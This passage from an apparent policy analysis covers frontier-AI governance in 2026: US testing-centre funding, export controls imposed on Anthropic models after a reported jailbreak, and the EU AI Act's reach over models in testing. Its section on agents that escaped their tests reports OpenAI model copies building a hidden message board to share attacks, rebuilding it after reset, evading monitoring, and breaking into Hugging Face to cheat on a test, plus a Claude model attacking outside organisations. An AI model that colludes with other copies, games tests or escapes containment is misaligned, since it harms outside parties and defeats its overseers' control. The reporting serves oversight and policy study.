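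Obernolte himself called that sum insufficient for the centre's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. At $20 million, the centre would still have only about a quarter of the British budget. The bill would only authorise that spending, and Congress would then have to approve it each year. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

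The bill requires a study of whether to move the centre from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work, but it would also bring its own priorities. A military department might test a model's value as a weapon more thoroughly than its safety. Other proposals would create a new federal body, such as an Office of AI Security.

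Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* makes a broader case for legislation, arguing that AI policy should keep working when an administration is hostile or incompetent, much as an aircraft can land after losing an engine. Biden's order lasted only until the first week of the next administration. The essay recommends that Congress establish technical capacity in law and spread it beyond the executive branch, for example by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised legislators on science. It also supports a bill that would let AI whistleblowers take their case to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days.

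Spreading authority has drawbacks, which the essay accepts. It can slow down a future government with good plans, and some states and committees will make poor decisions. In testing, several small teams could also end up competing for the same few experts and asking the same companies for access.

A statute would also give the centre only limited protection. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995, and the Chemical Safety Board has had vacant seats despite its statute. A law that only listed the centre's tasks would not have prevented Burns's removal or the order to stop publishing. To prevent similar actions, Congress would have to limit the grounds for dismissing a director and require the centre to publish its results by a deadline, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker.

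## Export controls used to stop a model release

The Commerce Department's testing centre can't make a company withdraw a model, but in June 2026 the department used export controls to force a withdrawal. It told Anthropic that no foreigner could use the company's two most advanced models without a government licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone.

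### The voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding security flaws in software to distribute more widely (Fortune, 2026). The White House then considered reviewing such models before release. In May Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

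President Trump's 2 June executive order was milder. A draft had asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected, and the final version cut this to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The test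 did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. NIST, whose centre was already testing models for both hacking and biological risks, had only a consulting role.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but it does not promise that the government will never block a release. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

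### How export controls work

Export controls are meant to keep useful technology away from hostile armed forces and weapons programmes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips. A company may need a licence to sell abroad, depending on the item, the buyer and the destination. The bureau's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

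The law also covers technology that never leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, this counts as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are lawful permanent residents (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The bureau usually makes rules in public, but it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Secrecy is useful there because a buyer who saw a public warning could rush to order before the rule took effect.

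Companies have little protection against a mistaken letter. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general federal laws on public rulemaking and judicial review. A company therefore usually can't ask a court to overturn a decision merely because it was unreasonable, and has to argue instead that the government exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution. People who wilfully violate the Act can go to prison.

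### From 9 to 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class technology with safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Security researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, about a day after the researchers' discovery.

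The department did not publish the letter, but journalists obtained copies. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a more restricted related model, Mythos 5. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick told Anthropic that he feared this kind of diversion, according to Dawn's *US saw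 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

The argument in Washington was about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said it made Fable usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The company also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

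A jailbreak that helps Chinese spies would help an American criminal just as much. Yet Anthropic could have obeyed the order and kept selling Fable to Americans, including criminals, if it had been able to check every user's nationality. The order took effect immediately, however, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem.

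### How the models came back

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model that the testing centre later assessed. Lawfare notes that the company advertised access without borders. On 15 June technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials and began daily talks.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order.

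Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which allowed organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this meant.

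OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model broadly.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and the company restored access the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He did not explain in the statement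 how those risks had changed in 18 days, and other developers could not learn from it which safeguards would be enough.

### An old law with a new use

Lutnick's order was conversion, because the department changed its view of what counts as an export while the wording of the export law stayed the same. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export if the customers received no source code or technology. Anthropic's customers use its models this way, and the models stay on the company's servers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

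The order of 2 June, by contrast, was layering, since it added a voluntary programme to the duties of existing agencies. The programme soon became hard to separate from the export controls, because when officials asked OpenAI to limit its release, the company had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused.

In this case, the prediction of Mahoney and Thelen's two-by-two depends on whose veto one counts. Opponents of AI regulation could block a new statute in Congress, and the grid predicts drift when vetoes are strong and rules are loose. But nobody could block Lutnick's letter in advance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. If one counts only vetoes over the letter, they were weak, and the grid correctly predicts conversion. Hacker's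 version predicts conversion more directly because it counts the barriers to a new statute separately from the barriers to using an existing one in a new way.

The FTC's conversion took years and happened in public. The Commerce Department reinterpreted the export law in a private letter.

### Whether the law allowed it

Legal scholars disagreed about the order from the start. Rozenshtein considered its legal basis plausible but doubted that it could justify a ban on all foreign access. Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run their own copy. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. The government could also argue that particular answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. But it could justify banning every answer on that basis only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not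 reliably stop the dangerous ones.

Mayer Brown says that the regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, and that nobody had previously used it to require licences for every foreigner in the world. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, neither export law nor the president's sanctions powers squarely supported the order.

Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court had struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February. But Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left a court with little to cancel. An agency can use a doubtful power repeatedly if it can impose an order for a few weeks and lift it before a judge rules.

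### What the export power achieved and missed

Anthropic complied within hours. Neither the voluntary framework nor the testing centre could have produced this result, and no agency designed for the purpose existed. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the government removed a dangerous tool from public use three days after its release. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

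The order also took the models away from people using them for defence. When Mythos 5 partly returned, the first approved users included organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and they had gone two weeks without it.

Foreign access is also a poor measure of danger. If only a company's own staff use a model, and they are all citizens or permanent residents, there may be no export to control. The model could still escape its operators' control. OpenAI itself was running the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and no foreign customer had to be involved. An export order also can't make a developer test a model or report an accident.

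The bureau has more money than the testing centre but a much wider remit. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover dual-use trade of every kind. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, compared its budget to the cost of a few fighter jets. The House members asked which officials or outside experts had evaluated the models before the June order. The question is fair, because the bureau's staff are mainly experienced in licensing and investigating illegal sales, which is very different work.

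Some of the order's defects came from the bureau's older purpose, which led the department to respond to a worry about weak safeguards with a rule about nationality. Critics also suspect that the administration's political aims distorted the order. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

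There is also evidence that the controls weren't retaliation. One of Anthropic's own investors raised the alarm, the administration lifted the controls fairly quickly, and it soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well. The public record doesn't settle the question, and because the law lets officials act without giving reasons, an honest decision is hard to tell from a vindictive one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do about it.

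### Licensing without a published standard

The 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework passed without public confirmation that the framework existed, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer that joined could also share its models with foreign governments, as Britain's AI Security Institute needs. In November the National Cyber Director refused to release key documents, which left these questions open.

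Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the individual steps add up to licensing, because the government sets a standard, decides who gets early access and approves the public release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had expressed much the same view by 26 June.

OpenAI was technically free to refuse, and one delayed launch is weak evidence of a permanent system. But a threat can still lead companies to comply even if it is never carried out again. The arrangement also lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that no criteria have been established for a trusted partner. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving its own party early access to a powerful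 model before an election and denying it to the other party.

### Powers short of a shutdown

Rasser, in the defence journal War on the Rocks, argues that the government needs options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Rasser proposes that Congress create a review agency around NIST's testing centre and give it the power to order remedies that match the danger.

| What the agency finds | What it could order |
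|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer reduces the risk |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release, mostly while the developer ran its own tests. After a credible warning of a serious threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse without independent confirmation and a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result.

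Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have its own test results for the model and would only need to check one specific claim. That is reasonable for a jailbreak that testers can reproduce, but a suspicion that a model is hiding its abilities is harder to check. In June, Anthropic's account of the facts would have put Fable in the first row of the table, while Sacks's account would have put it in the last, so the remedies depend on an evaluator whom both sides believe.

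Many AI safety specialists consider the testing centre too exposed to politics for this role. Rasser agrees that it currently is, and proposes fixed terms for its leaders, protected funding and a requirement to publish its findings. The centre has about 30 staff and had completed more than 40 evaluations by July. Having orders expire at a deadline would protect companies from an indefinite ban, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released because the agency had fallen behind, as the EPA did with its chemical evaluations.

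Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. A law granting that power would give companies clearer rules than the export order did, but a review triggered by a planned release would still miss a model that its developer never intended to release.

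## The EU AI Act: general-purpose models added to a product-safety law

The European Union has a statute for frontier models, but most of its duties also depend on a company putting a model on the market. The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is largely a product-safety law about particular uses of AI, and negotiators added its chapter on general-purpose models after the bill was under way. The chapter gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over frontier developers that no federal agency in the United States has by statute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations while the agents' developers were still testing them, so the chapter faced a case that product law rarely has to deal with.

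### A law about uses

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021 and structured it like the EU's laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer checks its product against safety requirements and puts the CE mark on it before sale. National authorities inspect goods on the market and can order dangerous ones withdrawn. Technical standards spell out the requirements in detail, and officials presume that a product meeting the standards also meets the law.

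The Commission sorted uses of AI by risk. It proposed to ban a few, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety part in an already regulated product. Developers of high-risk systems would have to keep records, test for accuracy, allow for human oversight and complete an assessment before sale. Chatbot developers would only have to make sure people were told they were talking to a machine, and most other AI would face no new rules.

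The scheme depended on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its developer had in mind and described in the instructions. A CV-screening program has an obvious purpose, but a general model may have none. If a recruitment firm built a screening tool on such a model, the proposal would have covered the tool and made the firm responsible for training data it had never seen. The list of high-risk uses did not include helping someone make a pathogen, because nobody sells software for that purpose, so the proposal missed the underlying model's more dangerous abilities.

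### How the models got in

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted to apply versions of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and left the Commission to work out the details later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for separate duties on the developers of "foundation models". Weatherbed reported in The Verge that month that lawmakers had debated treating every general-purpose system as high-risk. OpenAI had lobbied for several amendments, some of which ended up in the text.

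In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more country to block the whole law in the Council. The compromise reached that December set light requirements for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable, and left the details to a code of practice.

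This was layering, but the negotiators added the new rules to a bill rather than an existing statute, which made them easier to pass. A separate law on frontier models would have needed its own Commission proposal and its own majority, despite opposition from three of the largest member states. Governments had already spent more than two years on the AI Act, so they had good reason to settle.

### Which models the chapter covers

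The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. All developers of such models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also write technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk.

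The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. Developers can estimate the total before training by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. A model with twice as many parameters trained on the same data needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it.

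A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The company therefore has to prove that its model is safe enough for the lighter rules, much as a chemical maker has to supply safety data under REACH.

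Like OSHA's list of chemicals, a compute threshold can miss something dangerous, so the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. South Korea's compute threshold is ten times higher.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

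A developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

These duties take up less than a page of the Act. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which was published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company must decide beforehand how much risk it will accept, and explain in a report to the Commission why a model stays within that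 limit. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis for the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) points out that the Code also covers how developers use models internally. Under the Code, an ability to automate AI research counts as a source of systemic risk, and developers are asked to describe how they use a model to build or test other models.

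Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show in some other way that they comply, so the Code is more than a voluntary promise of the kind American developers have made to NIST. The Code is also easier to revise than the Act, which suits a field where testing methods change every few months.

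### The AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office inside its digital department in January 2024. National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses, but only the Commission can enforce those on general-purpose models. A developer therefore can't pick its regulator by moving its European headquarters, whereas OpenAI in effect picked its data protection regulator that way while Italy's authority was investigating it. But EU law makes data protection authorities independent, while the AI Office answers to commissioners who also negotiate trade with the American government.

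The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint outside experts to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

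The Commission first used these powers in late August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and can be fined if it still does not answer.

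It is harder to tell whether the office has enough people. The structure the Commission announced in May 2024 planned for more than 140 staff across five units, only one of which specialised in the safety of very capable models. Others promoted AI research, robotics and the spread of AI through the economy, so the office combines regulation with promotion, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did until 1974. The safety unit has its own staff, which offers some protection against neglect.

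Other signs suggest that the office was still building its capacity when its powers began. The scientific panel, which is supposed to warn it about dangerous models, met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, the office also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of the riskiest models. Seeking advice is sensible, but it suggests that the office had not settled how to run a type of test it may need.

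### Agents that escaped their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents broke in to cheat on a cybersecurity test they were taking, and that they stole no customer data.

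*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, summarises the further details that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference in August. Many copies of the model were supposed to work separately, but some turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where one copy could post a working attack for the others to use. OpenAI found the board, reset it and closed the flaws that had made it possible. A copy that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the sharing eventually led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

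OpenAI's monitoring of the models did not flag the problem. Staff noticed it about two months late, when unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. Küsters reports that some of the models' written reasoning identified the actions as illegitimate, but a monitor has to find such passages among millions of test runs.

Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Agents also took unsanctioned action against real systems or people in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, which recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

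### The case that the Act does not apply

Applying safety rules only from the point of sale makes sense for most products. A toy that breaks in the manufacturer's laboratory cannot choke a child, so inspecting every prototype would cost a great deal and protect nobody. Article 2(8) of the AI Act accordingly exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

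Küsters argues that the OpenAI incident probably falls into this gap, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that companies have no clear channel for reporting such an event to the AI Office, and that the public knows about this one mostly because the two companies chose to disclose it.

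Other parts of the Act support this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, adds that the duties should apply once a model is on the market. Recitals are not binding on their own, but judges use them to interpret the articles.

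The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. An American company does not place a model on that market by testing it on American servers, even if the model then attacks a company with European users.

### The case that it does

The simplest reply is that at least one of the models was already a product. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, from an association of small technology companies, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol took part and that OpenAI sells it in Europe, so OpenAI must secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption covers only testing before release. DW reported that GPT-5.6 had launched earlier in July, so the exact dates matter, as does how much of the attack came from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the unreleased model. OpenAI seems to have taken the Act seriously, since Euractiv reported that it notified the EU of the hack under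 the Act.

Another argument relies on the duty to reduce risk, which is broader than the duty to report incidents. Article 55 requires a provider to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code applies this duty to the model's whole life, including the period before release, and signatories agree to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. On this view, OpenAI may have breached the duty by poorly assessing what the agents might do, even though the hack happened in a test. But these duties apply only to models that the Act covers. If a company abandoned a model after a disastrous test and never sold it, a court might find that the duties had never begun.

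Lawyers could also cite the end of Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, since the agents acted in the real world. This argument looks weak because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep the agents in a closed environment.

Pistillo examines a related situation, in which a company keeps a model for its own staff. Under the Act, a developer "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union. This phrase applies to systems, not to models, and a system is a model plus the software that lets it act. Pistillo argues that companies nearly always build a model into a system before their staff use it, and that the model can then count as being on the market too under Recital 97. The recital exempts purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential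 to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A developer sells a model in the EU | Yes |
| It tests a model that it already sells there | Probably, because the exemption covers only earlier tests |
| It tests a new model that it later sells | Disputed; the duty to reduce risk may reach back to development |
| Its staff in the EU use an unreleased model for everyday work | Probably, on Pistillo's reading |
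| Its staff use such a model only outside the EU | Uncertain, though use of the system's output in the EU may be enough |
| It tests a model that it never sells or uses | Probably not |
| It builds a model solely for scientific research | No |

Even Pistillo, who favours a broad reading, puts research and testing before internal use outside the Act. The law is therefore weakest at the stage when a developer first finds out what a new model can do. American chemical-accident rules avoid this gap because they apply according to what a plant stores, whether or not the company has sold any of it. Küsters offers aviation as another example to follow, since its independent investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. Küsters suggests that the Commission could explain how to report incidents in testing, through the Code or official guidance, or set up a separate mechanism. A voluntary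 code could do this quickly for its signatories, but a company that had not signed could still rely on the exemption.

### The planned investigations

The Commission seems ready to test the broader reading. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that requests to the leading developers covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, framed the matter as a question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

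On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the people behind the report thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

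The American FTC, which has no AI statute, sent document demands to the same two companies in October. At this stage the EU's dedicated law had not obviously made enforcement faster. Its advantage is that the Commission can next test the models and order changes to them without having to show that anyone deceived a customer. A company could challenge any fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the Commission lost there, the ruling would confirm the gap in the law and put pressure on legislators to close it.

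### What the shared law made possible

The Act's main achievement is that its duties are legally binding. Schwab and colleagues compared 20 jurisdictions, leaving out the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Three of the EU's largest members had wanted a voluntary scheme, so a separate bill would probably not have produced binding duties in the same years.

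The product-law design also gave the EU a familiar legal basis for the Act. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they leave national security to the member states. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely. The Commission had used this power for product laws many times, and lawyers knew how to defend it. A law aimed purely at catastrophic risk would have had a less certain basis. But relying on Article 114 means the Act has to regulate a market, which is one reason its duties are clearest for models on sale.

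It is uncertain whether the rules affect models outside Europe, and Schwab and colleagues describe two views. On the first, the rules have less effect abroad than EU privacy law did. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with that law and had little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere, but they can sell the same AI model everywhere and give the extra paperwork only to European customers. On the second, the rules do affect models elsewhere, because the safety measures in the Code apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. If the second view is right, people in other countries benefit from duties that their own governments have not imposed.

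### A law that others can reopen

The drawback of regulating general-purpose models and high-risk uses in the same statute became visible in 2025 and 2026, when the EU set out to simplify its digital rules. The trouble started with the rules on high-risk uses, because standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed and member states were late in setting up supervisory authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, cites both delays as reasons for changing the Act.

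Once the Act was open to amendment, negotiators could bring in other subjects. A paper by the Council of the EU (2026) lists topics for talks in April, including a ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes and the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities. Parliament also wanted to move a group of products out of the part of the Act that applies to them directly and leave their AI rules to the separate laws on each product. The final regulation did this only for machinery. For the other products in the group, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal protection.

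The July amendments did not change the dates in the frontier chapter. The table compares the original timetable, from the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with the amended one.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban on sexual deepfakes added |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
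| Commission's enforcement powers over models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Compliance by models sold before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |

So far, the delays to the narrow-AI rules have not held back the duties on frontier models, but a future round could. A company that wants weaker duties for its models no longer has to persuade anyone to reopen the Act, because makers of machinery or medical devices may get it reopened first. Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, already considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Still, the model chapter is far more secure than NIST's testing centre or the American grant conditions on pathogen research, because changing it requires a proposal from the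 Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council.

The amendments also gave the AI Office more work. It alone will supervise many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, even when the model and the system come from different firms in the same group. The Commission also gains powers to supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and the office may set up a testing scheme for companies that want regulatory guidance. Some of this could help with frontier oversight, since the office will learn how people use the models and what goes wrong.

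But much of the new work will concern narrow-AI rules, and it will come with complaints from people who have been harmed. A person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can write to a regulator, a newspaper and a member of the European Parliament. Careless testing of an unreleased model draws no such complaints. As the multitask model predicts, the frontier work will suffer if it needs the same engineers and lawyers as the narrow-AI work.

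The legislators seem to have noticed the problem. In Recital 29 of the amending regulation, they urge the Commission to give the office adequate money and equipment and enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. They set no number and leave the amount to the EU's annual budgets and its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

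## Twenty jurisdictions that govern AI through older bodies

The EU is unusual in having binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues looked for such duties in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, and published their results in August 2026. None of the 20 hosts a frontier developer, so their governments have to deal with models that companies build elsewhere. France counts as having no frontier developer, even though Mistral trains general-purpose models there, because outside estimates put those models below 10²⁶ training operations. The study shows how often governments give AI work to existing bodies, but it is much weaker evidence of how well those bodies do it.

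### How the researchers counted

In June and July 2026, five researchers searched statute databases, official gazettes and the websites of ministries and regulators, working from original texts rather than summaries. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it had rules about risks particular to such models. A document with any rule about loss of control, or about AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, qualified automatically. The researchers left out court rulings and anything on defence or national security. They ended up with 101 documents, ranging from statutes to national strategies.

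They then looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. They normally counted one section of a document as one provision, and found 382. Claude, an AI model, helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the source.

The team also recorded absences, to distinguish countries without rules from countries nobody had examined. A researcher could enter a "confirmed absence" only after finishing the search and sending the results to an outside expert who knew of no further document. South Africa had nothing in any of the four areas. The team recorded 205 absences in total, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so it seems to have recorded many absences document by document.

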